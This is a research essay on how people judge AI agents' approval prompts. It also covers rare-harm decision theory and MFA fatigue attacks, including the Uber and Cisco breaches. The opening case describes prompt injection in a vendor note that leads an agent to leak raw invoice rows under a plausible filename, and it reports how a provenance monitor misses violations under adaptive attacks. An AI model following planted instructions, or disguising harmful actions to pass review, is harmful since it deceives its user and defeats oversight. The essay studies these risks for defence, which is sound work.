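Even a prompt that describes the next action accurately can leave out what makes it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile her suppliers' invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. An attacker has planted instructions for the agent in one vendor's note, a technique called prompt injection. The agent follows them and copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks the user whether it may send `report.csv` to the auditor.

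If the user approves this request, the auditor will receive the raw rows, which the user ruled out at the start. Yet every part of the request looks right. The agent may send email, the user named the auditor as the recipient, and `report.csv` is a plausible name for the file the user expects. Reading the invoices and writing a file were also part of the task. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in contrast to a local violation, such as an email to a prohibited address, which anyone can see in the call itself.

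A rule that checks one call at a time would miss the problem for the same reason the user does. She could find it by opening the attachment and seeing rows instead of totals, but a prompt that shows only the file's name gives her no reason to open it. To judge the request from the prompt alone, she would need to see her original instruction, the exact file and recipient, and how the agent made the file.

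### Four ways to show the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested how much of this information people need, and in what form. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

The simplest interface gave a short description of the action, like a conventional prompt. A fuller one added the exact call, including its file and recipient. The log interface showed all of this, plus the user's original instruction and a chronological list of everything the agent had done so far.

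The remaining interface, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contains the same facts as the log but arranges them differently. It quotes the original instruction at the top and shows the file's history beside the pending call. A statement directly above the buttons connects that history to the call. In the invoice case it begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The reviewer can open the events that support the statement. The ledger gives no verdict, so she still has to compare the statement with the instruction herself.

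| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact call | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

With the conventional prompt, people approved more than half of the harmful requests and 92% of the harmless ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but the prompt left out much of the information they needed. They were not worn out, since they made only a dozen decisions in a session of about 20 minutes.

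Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 of 120 with the short description to 39 of 120 with the log, a drop too large to put down to chance. But the median decision took more than twice as long, and reviewers rated the work as considerably more demanding. With the ledger, reviewers refused 37 more harmful requests and 7 more harmless ones than with the short description, so a small part of the extra caution was indiscriminate.

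The last step is less certain. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger, against 39 with the log. After adjusting for the type and length of the task, the order of the decisions, and differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% credible interval, the range that very probably contains the true effect, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may be considerably better than the log, or no better. The time saving, about five seconds per decision, is slightly more certain, but its interval also comes close to zero. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

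The ledger didn't help with the hardest cases, violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these with either interface. A single sentence may be too short to convey such a chain. Reviewers using the ledger also approved 7 of 40 local violations, even though the offending detail was on the screen, in the call itself.

All the statements in this experiment were correct. In real use, software would have to produce them, and Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do so. It records the calls that the agent actually makes and never relies on the agent's own description of them. It also tracks where each file came from. If the agent makes a new file *z′* from inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the monitor gives the new file the ancestry of them all:

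*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z₁*) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*)

Here *L* is the set of sources that a file descends from. The rule is deliberately cautious, because it keeps a sensitive source on record even if the agent copied nothing from it. In the invoice case, ancestry alone can't show whether the agent followed the instruction, since a file containing only totals also descends from the raw rows. The monitor also has to record whether the agent added the rows up or copied them, and compare that with the instruction.

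In tests on 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed 7 and marked 6 as having too little evidence to judge. It also raised 5 false alerts on 120 harmless requests. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but 60 when attackers adapted their methods and 51 when parts of the record were missing. When the monitor misses a violation, a reviewer could see a well-organized screen with nothing suspicious on it. The researchers acknowledge that a confident but wrong statement might make people less careful than no statement would, and they haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice such an error.

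### Quicker checks and misplaced confidence

There is evidence that a clearer display can make people surer without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser while the user follows its progress. In the first study, people and the agent worked on tasks together, and many errors got through. Ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong result. One participant's agent reported that it had added three items to a food order, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

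The researchers then gave people different kinds of summaries of the agent's work and asked them to judge whether its finished answer was correct. People found the fewest errors when the summary was a flowchart of the process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. But an agent can make mistakes in carrying out a sensible plan, and a summary of the plan doesn't show them.

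In the last study, researchers built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. They report its effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large. People found errors faster (−0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the older display (0.85).

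These figures are rough because the study had 12 participants, and they were checking finished answers rather than approving actions in advance. In the ledger study, by contrast, reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The results may differ because the ledger drew attention to the one fact that mattered, while the Magentic-UI interface gave an orderly account of everything the agent had assumed. Both studies are too small to settle the question.

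People can also check an agent's work extensively and still miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising agents ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A user's feeling that she understands a request is therefore weak evidence that she does.

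### Stating reasons before approving

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents demand judgement from users without supporting it. To answer an approval prompt properly, a user has to assess the step as an expert would, remember the agent's plan and what it has done so far, and foresee what could go wrong, all while trying to get her own work done. They write that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if "the human can independently see into the loop".

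Mitchell and colleagues also expect the problem to grow with use. A user who hands a kind of work to an agent practises it less, and so becomes worse at judging it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators are least prepared to step in when they are needed. Beginners may never acquire the knowledge needed to judge the work. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other kinds of automation or other uses of AI, such as essay writing. It plausibly applies to approval prompts too, but this is not yet established.

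One proposed remedy is deliberate friction. According to the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy, the central proposal is that users should have to state the reasons, assumptions or line of thought behind their approval before giving it, so that they think for themselves before they click. This would not be required for every minor decision.

Asking users to explain why an action is safe requires more of them than asking them to copy out a publisher's name. Some people copied out "Miicr0s0ft" and installed the program anyway. A user who has to give a reason may realize that she doesn't know what the file involved contains.

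Asking users to state their reasons can expose thoughtless approvals, but it can't supply missing evidence, and many people who approve a bad action do have a reason. In the Magentic-UI studies, participants who accepted wrong answers said the process looked reasonable. In the invoice case, a user with a conventional approval prompt could truthfully write that the auditor needs the report and that she asked the agent to send it. Her approval would still be wrong, because the fact that matters isn't on her screen.

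Users who are repeatedly asked for a reason may also settle on a stock phrase that gets them past the question. A question with a checkable answer would be harder to get past this way. For example, the software could ask whether `report.csv` contains totals or rows and compare the user's answer with its own record. This is possible only if the software already has a good record of what the agent did, and it is unclear whether people would tolerate such questions, even for the few requests that deserve them.

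## Rare dangers and the cost of reading every prompt

A programmer who understands an accurate prompt will still sometimes be unsure how to answer it, because a harmful clean-up can look much like a harmless one. She has to decide how suspicious a request must look before she refuses it. She also has to decide whether to read closely at all, since reading takes time and nearly every request is harmless. Both are problems in decision theory, and when harm is rare, the solutions favour approval surprisingly strongly.

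### How much suspicion is enough

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s, describes choices of this kind. It gives every request a score for how suspicious it looks to the reviewer. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but scores vary within each group, so they form two overlapping bell-shaped curves. In the standard version, which *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* sets out, the curves have equal widths. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"). A reviewer with a *d′* of 0 can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and one with a *d′* of 4 rarely confuses them.

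She refuses any request that scores above her threshold, which reflects how cautious she is. If she lowers it, she catches more harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones. Her sensitivity depends on what she knows and what the prompt shows her.

The theory can separate these two effects in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Calculated from the pooled answers, the reviewers' *d′* was about 1.3 with the short description and 1.8 with the ledger. The ledger also lowered their threshold, which is why they refused slightly more harmless requests.

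The best threshold depends on the base rate *b* and on the cost of each error. Suppose that approving a harmful request costs *H*, and that refusing a harmless one costs *K*, because the agent stops and the user has to sort the matter out. Correct answers cost nothing. For a request with score *x*, she should refuse if approving has the larger expected cost:

P(harmful | *x*) × *H* > P(harmless | *x*) × *K*

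P(harmful | *x*) is the probability that a request with that score is harmful. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful are the odds before she looked at it, *b* / (1 − *b*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often a harmful request gets that score than a harmless one does. She should therefore refuse when:

likelihood ratio > β, where β = ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*K* / *H*)

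The best threshold is a score of *d′*/2 + ln(β)/*d′*, measured from the centre of the harmless curve. If half of all requests are harmful and the two errors are equally bad, β is 1 and the threshold is midway between the centres of the two curves. If 1% are harmful and the errors are still equally bad, β is 99, so she should refuse only when a request's score is at least 99 times as likely among harmful requests as among harmless ones.

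### What rarity does to an ideal reviewer

The table applies the formula to a reviewer with a *d′* of 2, slightly better than the volunteers with the ledger. She never tires and always sets the best threshold.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Catch rate if *H* = *K* | Harmless requests refused if *H* = *K* | Catch rate if *H* = 100 × *K* | Harmless requests refused if *H* = 100 × *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
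| 1 in 2 | 84% | 16% | over 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.05% | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.3% | under 0.001% | 31% | 0.6% |

A low catch rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, and approving it is a hundred times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the ideal reviewer approves 69% of the harmful requests. She already refuses about 40 harmless requests for each harmful one she stops, and more caution would do more harm than good. Catching 84% would be justified only if approving a harmful request were about 2,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. She would then refuse about 16% of harmless requests, and few people would keep using such an agent.

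Better evidence helps the reviewer far more than greater caution. With a *d′* of 4 and the costs in the last two columns, the ideal reviewer catches 89% of harmful requests even when only one request in 2,000 is harmful, and refuses only 0.3% of harmless ones. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Better Decisions through Science*, similarly distinguish methods that make a yes-or-no diagnosis more accurate from methods that balance the cases it finds against its false alarms. Both kinds of method have limits here. If a command runs a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show, the harmful and harmless versions look identical, and no threshold can separate them.

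### Searching for what is seldom there

Psychologists have tested whether real people also become more willing to say "nothing here" when danger is rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). In another test from the 2005 paper, people missed 11% of targets that appeared 44% of the time, 25% of those that appeared 10% of the time, and 52% of those that appeared 1% of the time.

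Professionals also miss rare targets, as Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, readers of mammograms missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers when they were in a set where cancer was common.

The effect grows as targets become rarer. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players screen luggage. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. For the 30 of 78 illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, the detection rate was only 27%. Players may also have had too little practice with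 these items to recognize them.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see whether rarity affects sensitivity or the threshold. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were much higher, by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, while their sensitivity hardly changed (0.13, with a margin of error that includes zero). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but the direction is hardly in doubt. The threshold also falls when targets are very common. People raised more false alarms when 98% of simulated bags contained a target, according to a study abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010).

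So people say "no target" more readily when targets are rare, roughly as they should under the theory. But they may not allow enough for the harm a miss would do, so a user may let harmful requests through even when the stakes justify a much lower threshold for rejecting them.

It is less clear how strongly this applies to approval prompts. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. The rare-target effect appeared only with such feedback in a task where people matched unfamiliar faces, which is more like judging a single request than searching a picture is. An agent's user gets lopsided feedback, because the work visibly moves forward after a harmless approval and may do so after a harmful one too. She is then more likely to conclude that dangerous actions are rare than to learn that she approved one.

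People may also miss rare targets because their attention wanders, not only because their threshold shifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of searches, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This may be hard to distinguish from a shifted threshold in practice, because someone who answers "no target" while thinking about something else makes more misses and fewer false alarms, just like someone with a high threshold.

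According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection of the rare ones. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from non-targets. An employer could copy this method by planting fake harmful requests among the real ones, but users would then refuse more harmless actions too.

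### When reading pays for itself

So far the reviewer has read each request before judging it. Reading itself takes effort, which she can avoid by approving everything unread.

Suppose that reading a prompt properly costs *r* in time, and that a careful reader catches a share *c* of harmful requests. Someone who approves everything unread catches none. The average benefit of reading one prompt is the chance that the request is harmful, times the chance that reading exposes it, times the loss avoided. Reading pays if:

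*b* × *c* × *H* > *r*

Reading a prompt is like running a medical test, and doctors use similar reasoning when they decide whether to order one. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a "testing threshold", the probability of disease below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, given the test's reliability and risks.

An example with invented figures gives a sense of scale. A programmer gets 200 prompts a day and takes 20 seconds to read each one. Her time is worth 60 dollars an hour, one request in 2,000 is harmful, and she catches 80% of the harmful ones. The 200 prompts are plausible for heavy use, since Zhong and colleagues write that people turn prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session.

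Reading the prompts takes her 4,000 seconds a day, or about 67 minutes, and costs about 67 dollars, or 33 cents per prompt. Each reading has a 1/2,000 × 0.8, or 1 in 2,500, chance of stopping a harmful action. Stopping one therefore costs an average of 2,500 × 33.3 cents, or about 833 dollars, and reading is worthwhile only if the average harm exceeds that amount. A harmful request arrives on average every ten working days, and she catches one every twelve and a half.

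The result is sensitive to every assumption. Each row below changes one figure and keeps the others:

| Change to the example | Average harm above which reading pays |
|---|---|
| No change | $833 |
| One request in 200 is harmful | $83 |
| One request in 20,000 is harmful | $8,333 |
| She catches 20% of harmful requests | $3,333 |
| Each prompt costs her a minute, including the interruption | $2,500 |

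A catch rate of 80% is probably too high. Volunteers with the ledger refused 76% of harmful requests, and half of the requests they saw were harmful. If rarity affects approval prompts as it affects luggage screening, a programmer who meets one harmful request in 2,000 will catch a smaller share. The condition also leaves out needless refusals. If careful reading leads her to refuse 1% of harmless requests, and she loses five minutes to each refusal, the break-even harm rises to about 958 dollars.

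These are averages over all 200 prompts, and she doesn't have to treat every prompt alike. A command that lists files might not be worth two seconds of attention, while a payment to a new recipient could be worth several minutes. The software could therefore also use the condition to choose which prompts to show, but it would have to estimate *b* and *H* for each kind of action.

### Herley's defence of careless users

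Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used the same kind of arithmetic in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) to argue that people who ignore security advice are behaving sensibly. He writes the condition for worthwhile advice as ΔCost < Δ*p* × *H*, where Δ*p* is how much the advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim and *H* is the harm a victim suffers. Advice that fails this test does more harm than good, even if it makes people safer.

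Herley's main example is phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up their passwords. Security experts advised users to check web addresses for signs of a fake. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim lost ten hours clearing up, which averages about 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much time as it could save even if it prevented every attack. For the 180 million American adults then online, at twice the minimum wage, he valued the time spent checking at 15.9 billion dollars a year and the time lost by victims at 96 million dollars.

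Victims also lose money, but Herley estimated direct phishing losses in the United States at 60 million dollars a year, or 33 cents per user, and banks refunded most of that money. He found no evidence that a warning about a website's certificate had ever saved anybody, and concluded that practically all such warnings were false alarms.

He thinks advisers go wrong by comparing the effort of following their advice with the worst-case harm, when users care about the average harm. If a fraction *p* of users fall victim each year, the worst case is 1/*p* times as bad as the average. For phishing, the factor is about 270. Users who ignore the advice, he writes, show "a better understanding of the actual risks than those who would school them."

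The argument carries over to approval prompts with little change. If the programmer's average harm is below 833 dollars, she is right to approve everything unread, and a colleague who reads every prompt is wasting an hour a day. Her learned distrust of the prompts would then be justified. This defence applies only to the use of prompts to catch bad actions, and doesn't establish that she agreed to the actions she never read about.

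### The compliance budget

Herley's test treats each piece of advice separately, but the demands on users also add up. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. Employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves, both experienced and expected. They tolerated the inconvenience up to a point, then complied less. The researchers call this limited willingness the compliance budget and advise organizations to use it for the rules that matter most.

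If the budget exists, a needless prompt wastes more than the seconds it takes to read, because it also uses up willingness that users may need for a later prompt. Herley similarly concludes that once people have no effort left to give, they can follow new advice only by dropping old advice, even if the new advice takes little effort.

The catch rate *c* in the reading condition then falls as prompts accumulate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this with an agent whose software refers risky actions to a human reviewer. Each referral makes the simulated reviewer a little more likely to approve without checking. Referring more actions improves safety up to a point short of referring all of them, after which safety declines. The model uses real scored data about actions, but the reviewer's behavior is assumed, so the model can't establish that people tire in this way, only what would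 follow if they do.

The direct evidence for a budget is thin. Seventeen interviews aren't enough to establish how large it is, whether it refills overnight, or whether approval prompts draw on the same budget as password rules. Later interviews support the general idea. *Comply or die is dead* analyses the reasons 126 employees gave for breaking security policy, and a prominent one was the conflict they saw between security and productive work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who work with agents similarly said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review when short of time.

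That study also weakens one step in Herley's argument. He treats what users do as their judgment of whether the advice is worth the effort. But according to the study, the practitioners' repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Someone who approves an action to meet a deadline hasn't necessarily concluded that the risk is small.

### Who loses, how much, and how often

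The person who reads the prompt often doesn't bear the losses from a mistake. The users Herley describes could ignore phishing partly because their banks absorbed the losses. He also compares the total effort of all users with the total losses, and even by that measure phishing advice isn't worth the effort.

When an agent is used at work, reading its prompts can be worthwhile for everyone together but not for the person approving them. Suppose a programmer would bear a tenth of any loss, through blame and repair work, and her employer or its customers would bear the rest. If she bears the full cost of reading, it is worthwhile for her only when the average harm exceeds 8,333 dollars, but worthwhile for everyone together above 833. Between those figures, it is rational for her to approve without reading, and the others lose as a result. Her employer can narrow the gap by giving her time to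 read and counting it as work, but this doesn't help a customer whose data the agent leaks unless the employer is held responsible for the leak.

Averages are also harder to judge than Herley's phishing example suggests, because he assumed every victim lost the same ten hours. An agent with access to a company's systems can cause losses of very different sizes. Suppose that, of every 1,000 harmful requests, 999 would cost 50 dollars to put right and one would cost 2 million. The average is about 2,050 dollars, so in the example reading is well worth the programmer's time. But she gets one harmful request every ten working days, so she would wait about 40 years, on average, for the expensive one. Until then, each harmful request would cost 50 dollars, and she would conclude from experience that reading is a waste of time.

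Herley's method still works when a rare disaster dominates the average, but his confidence that ordinary users have a good sense of that average is then less justified. And if the rare loss would ruin the person or company that bears it, they may reasonably spend more to avoid it than they would lose on average, as people do when they buy insurance.

The base rate is even harder for a user to know. Ten days without a harmful request, or 2,000 prompts, would rule out only base rates above about 1 in 670 at the usual 95% level. At 1 in 670, the break-even harm in the example falls from 833 dollars to about 280. Even this assumes that she recognizes harmful requests when they appear, and if she approves prompts unread, she learns very little from ten uneventful days.

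Herley admits that researchers often don't know how frequently attacks succeed either, and he uses this against advisers who claim their advice is worth the effort. But this uncertainty also weakens the claim that ignoring the advice is safe. For agents, the share of requests that are dangerous can also change within a session. A programmer who has seen 5,000 harmless requests has learned little about the next one if the agent has just opened a web page where an attacker has planted instructions.

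Attackers also adapt to whether people read prompts. Herley notes that phishing sites almost never used certificates, because a faulty one would trigger a warning. This helps explain why he found nobody whom a warning had saved, but it also suggests that the warnings blocked one method of attack. Approval prompts may deter attackers in the same way, and a count of the harmful requests that users refuse would miss this benefit. If attackers learn that users approve agent requests without reading them, they no longer need to disguise a harmful command. They can also choose when a request arrives and how many times it is repeated.

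## Prompts used as a weapon: login-approval attacks and the 2022 Uber breach

Attackers already time and repeat login-approval prompts in this way. These prompts ask employees to confirm on their phones that they are logging in. They are much easier to answer than an agent's prompts, because employees only have to know whether they are logging in at that moment. Some people still approve logins that aren't theirs, and in September 2022 one such approval let an intruder into Uber's internal network.

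### How a stolen password produces prompts

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. In the push-based version, an employee types her username and password into a login page. The service checks the password and sends a notification to her registered phone, where she taps a button to approve or deny the login. If she approves, the service logs in the computer that sent the password.

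The service cannot detect who typed the password, so anyone who has stolen it can send approval requests to the account owner's phone at any hour, from any country, and again after each refusal. If the owner approves one, the thief is logged in. In an MFA fatigue attack, the thief keeps sending requests until this happens. According to Cisco Talos (2022), the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, people accept either by accident or to silence the notifications.

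In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, blames these attacks on what he calls simple approvals, which people can give without knowing anything about the login. He includes prompts that ask for a PIN. Entering a PIN takes more effort than a tap and helps to prove that the phone's owner is answering, but she can enter it for a thief's login as easily as for her own.

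The thief needs a working password to trigger an approval request, so if the owner gets a request she didn't cause, somebody else probably knows her password. Denying it keeps the thief out for the moment, but the requests can continue until she changes the password or the service blocks them.

### Two accounts of the Uber breach

According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), posted while the company was still investigating, malware had infected an external contractor's personal device and exposed the contractor's Uber password. The attacker probably bought the password on the dark web, then repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which kept the attacker out until the contractor eventually accepted one.

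Uber said the attacker likely bought the password. The Hacker News (2022) reported that Group-IB, a security company in Singapore, had found password-stealing malware affecting at least two Uber employees, in Brazil and Indonesia. Uber passwords could therefore have been on sale, but this doesn't prove that the attacker bought one.

The attacker gave a different account of how he got the password. According to HALOCK's *Uber Is Taken for a Ride by a Hacker Again*, he said he texted an Uber employee, posing as corporate IT, and persuaded the employee to reveal it. In messages that circulated among security researchers that week, someone claiming to be the attacker said he had sent the employee login requests for more than an hour, then posed as Uber IT on WhatsApp and said the requests would stop if the employee accepted one. Uber does not mention the hour of requests or the WhatsApp message.

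The accounts agree that the requests kept coming until the contractor gave in, but they differ on why. If the contractor tapped the wrong button or just wanted the requests to stop, limiting their number might have been enough. If the attacker's story is true, a message from someone who seemed to be in charge of the requests gave the contractor a plausible explanation for them and a way to end them. The requests would also have made the message more believable, because a stranger would not be expected to know about them. Neither account is neutral, since an attacker may exaggerate his cunning and a company may prefer not to describe how someone deceived its staff.

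### What one approval opened

The contractor's approval gave the attacker access to one account. Uber writes that he then got into several other employees' accounts, which eventually gave him elevated permissions in a number of tools, including Slack and Google's office software. Uber doesn't explain how he moved from the first account to the others, but messages attributed to the attacker describe a shared network folder with scripts that contained an administrator's password for the system where Uber kept other passwords.

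If that is right, someone at Uber had already made a more damaging mistake than the contractor's approval by leaving a master password in a file that an ordinary account could read. Without that file, the approval would have given the attacker only a contractor's access, and getting further would have been much harder.

He used his wider access to post a message to the whole company on Slack and to make some internal websites display an image. He also appears to have downloaded some Slack messages, as well as information from a tool the finance team used for invoices. He could open the dashboard where outside researchers report flaws in Uber's software, although Uber says it had fixed every flaw in the reports he could see. The company had found no sign that he reached the systems that run its apps, its customers' accounts, or the databases of card numbers and trip histories. When the request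 arrived, the contractor could not have known which of these systems approving it would put at risk.

Cisco had a similar breach four months earlier, and its report is more detailed. An attacker took over an employee's personal Google account, where the employee's browser had been saving passwords, including the one for Cisco. The attacker then sent the employee push requests, and over several days the employee also got phone calls from people who claimed to represent support organizations the employee trusted. The employee accepted a request.

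The attacker then registered several new devices for MFA on the employee's account, so after a single approval from the employee he could presumably approve later logins himself. He gained administrator rights and logged in to many systems, which alerted Cisco's incident team. Before the team removed him, he reached the domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts across a network, and copied employees' login data from them. According to Cisco Talos, the only other data he took were the contents of one employee's online folder, which were not sensitive, and the company found no evidence that he had reached critical systems such as those for product development.

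For weeks afterwards, the attacker tried to get back in. Cisco had made all its employees change their passwords, and he targeted those he thought had changed only one character. These attempts failed, but they show how persistent an attacker may be after being refused.

### How common the attacks are

About 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try, according to Weinert, who doesn't describe the Microsoft studies behind the figure. Some of them may accept out of habit, from approving prompts for their own daily logins. Repeated requests during an attack can't be the reason, because these users had received only one.

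A thief with 100 people's passwords doesn't need to wear anyone down with repeated requests. If each person has a 1% chance of accepting and they decide independently, sending one request to each gives a 63% chance that at least one accepts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Sending a hundred requests to the same person might work better or worse. Someone who has denied the first ten is probably more careful than average and may suspect an attack, but is also more likely to want the requests to stop.

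Microsoft has published several counts of these attacks, and they are hard to compare. In January 2023, Microsoft (2023) reported tens of thousands of MFA attacks of all kinds a month, compared with more than 1,000 password attacks every second. In its chart of risky sessions with several failed MFA attempts, 58% of the attempts were voice calls, 38% were push notifications and 3% were text messages. Microsoft later reported about 6,000 MFA fatigue attempts a day, or about 180,000 a month, for July 2022 to June 2023. The attacks may have grown quickly, or Microsoft may have counted them differently.

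Microsoft (2025) classed 0.0033% of the identity attacks it detected between April and June 2025 as attacks on MFA, and more than 97% as attempts to guess passwords. The share was tiny in 2023 too. At 1,000 password attacks a second, or 86 million a day, 6,000 fatigue attempts would come to less than 0.01%. Guessing passwords takes so little effort that guesses make up nearly all of such a count. But an MFA fatigue attack begins only after the attacker has a correct password, so it is much closer to a break-in than an average guess is.

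Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) counts incidents rather than attempts, pooling cases from many organizations. "Prompt bombing" appeared in it in large numbers for the first time, in 14% of social engineering incidents (those in which attackers manipulate people), according to a summary by the security company DomainTools. Verizon links this figure to a couple of large state-sponsored campaigns and to better reporting by the organizations that supply its data, so it is weak evidence of a general rise.

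Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* describes a common scheme in which attackers sign an employee up for so many mailing lists that her inbox fills with suspicious messages. Someone claiming to be from the help desk then contacts her on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program, and offers to fix the problem if she shares control of her computer. The Uber attacker claimed to have used the same method, with login requests instead of junk mail.

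Attackers got in by pretexting, which means inventing a situation to win someone's trust, in 6% of the breaches that Verizon analysed for 2026. In simulated attacks, the median share of people who fell for an approach by phone or text message was about 2%, against 1.4% for email. However, the phone and text figure comes from only 35 campaigns, compared with more than 8,000 for email.

### What the remedies leave open

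Companies can teach employees to refuse requests they didn't trigger, and Cisco Talos considers this training paramount. Okta's *MFA Fatigue* (2022) argues that it isn't enough because it leaves a heavy burden on people who are just trying to do their jobs. Okta, which sells login software, blames a lack of systems that stop these attacks early.

Okta has a commercial interest in this view, but the evidence on training supports it. In Verizon's 2025 data, about 1.5% of employees in the median organization clicked on simulated phishing emails despite regular training. Training did more to increase reporting. Reporting could also help against MFA fatigue, since an employee who reports a strange login request warns the company about a stolen password, even if a colleague would have approved the request.

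**Number matching** requires the user to type a two-digit number from the login page into the app on her phone before she can approve a login. If a thief is logging in, the number is on the thief's screen, so a user who tries to approve by reflex has nothing to type. This works because the number isn't in the prompt, unlike the words people had to copy in the typing exercises that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested.

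Weinert reports that number matching, together with details about the login, eliminated MFA fatigue attacks in Microsoft's studies of live customer systems. He gives no figures, and the claim concerns his own company's product. Even if he is right, an attacker can still tell the victim the number. Risky Biz News warns that attackers posing as IT staff have defeated the method by contacting employees. An attacker can also do this without a conversation by setting up a fake login page, forwarding the password the victim types there to the real service, and displaying the number that comes back.

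**Location details** give the user something to check. Weinert recommends that the prompt show the app and the login's apparent location. An employee in Lyon who sees a request from another continent has a strong reason to refuse, if she reads it. But the software infers the location from the internet address, and attackers can use someone else's. After the Cisco breach, the attacker tried to return through services that hide a user's location, then switched to home internet addresses. Microsoft's 2025 report lists imitating a user's location among the techniques attackers now use.

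Request limits would reduce repeated prompts by locking an account or pausing its requests after several refusals. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation* recommends strong lockout policies against what it calls MFA spray attacks. A limit doesn't protect the 1% of users who accept the first request, and an attacker can stay below it by spreading requests over several days or many employees. A strict limit also lets anyone with a stolen password lock the owner out of the account.

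Microsoft has since gone further. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Improved Authenticator Security to Thwart MFA Fatigue Attacks*, its phone app no longer sends notifications for some login requests, and the user sees them only if she opens the app. Someone who is really logging in will open it because she is expecting a request. Weinert said the change had prevented more than six million notifications, the vast majority caused by hackers. A caller posing as IT could still persuade the victim to open the app.

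A company can also automatically require a user to change her password after a suspicious login attempt that she didn't approve. The thief then no longer has a working password, so he can't trigger more approval requests. This helps less if malware on her device steals the new password too, or if she changes only one character of the old one.

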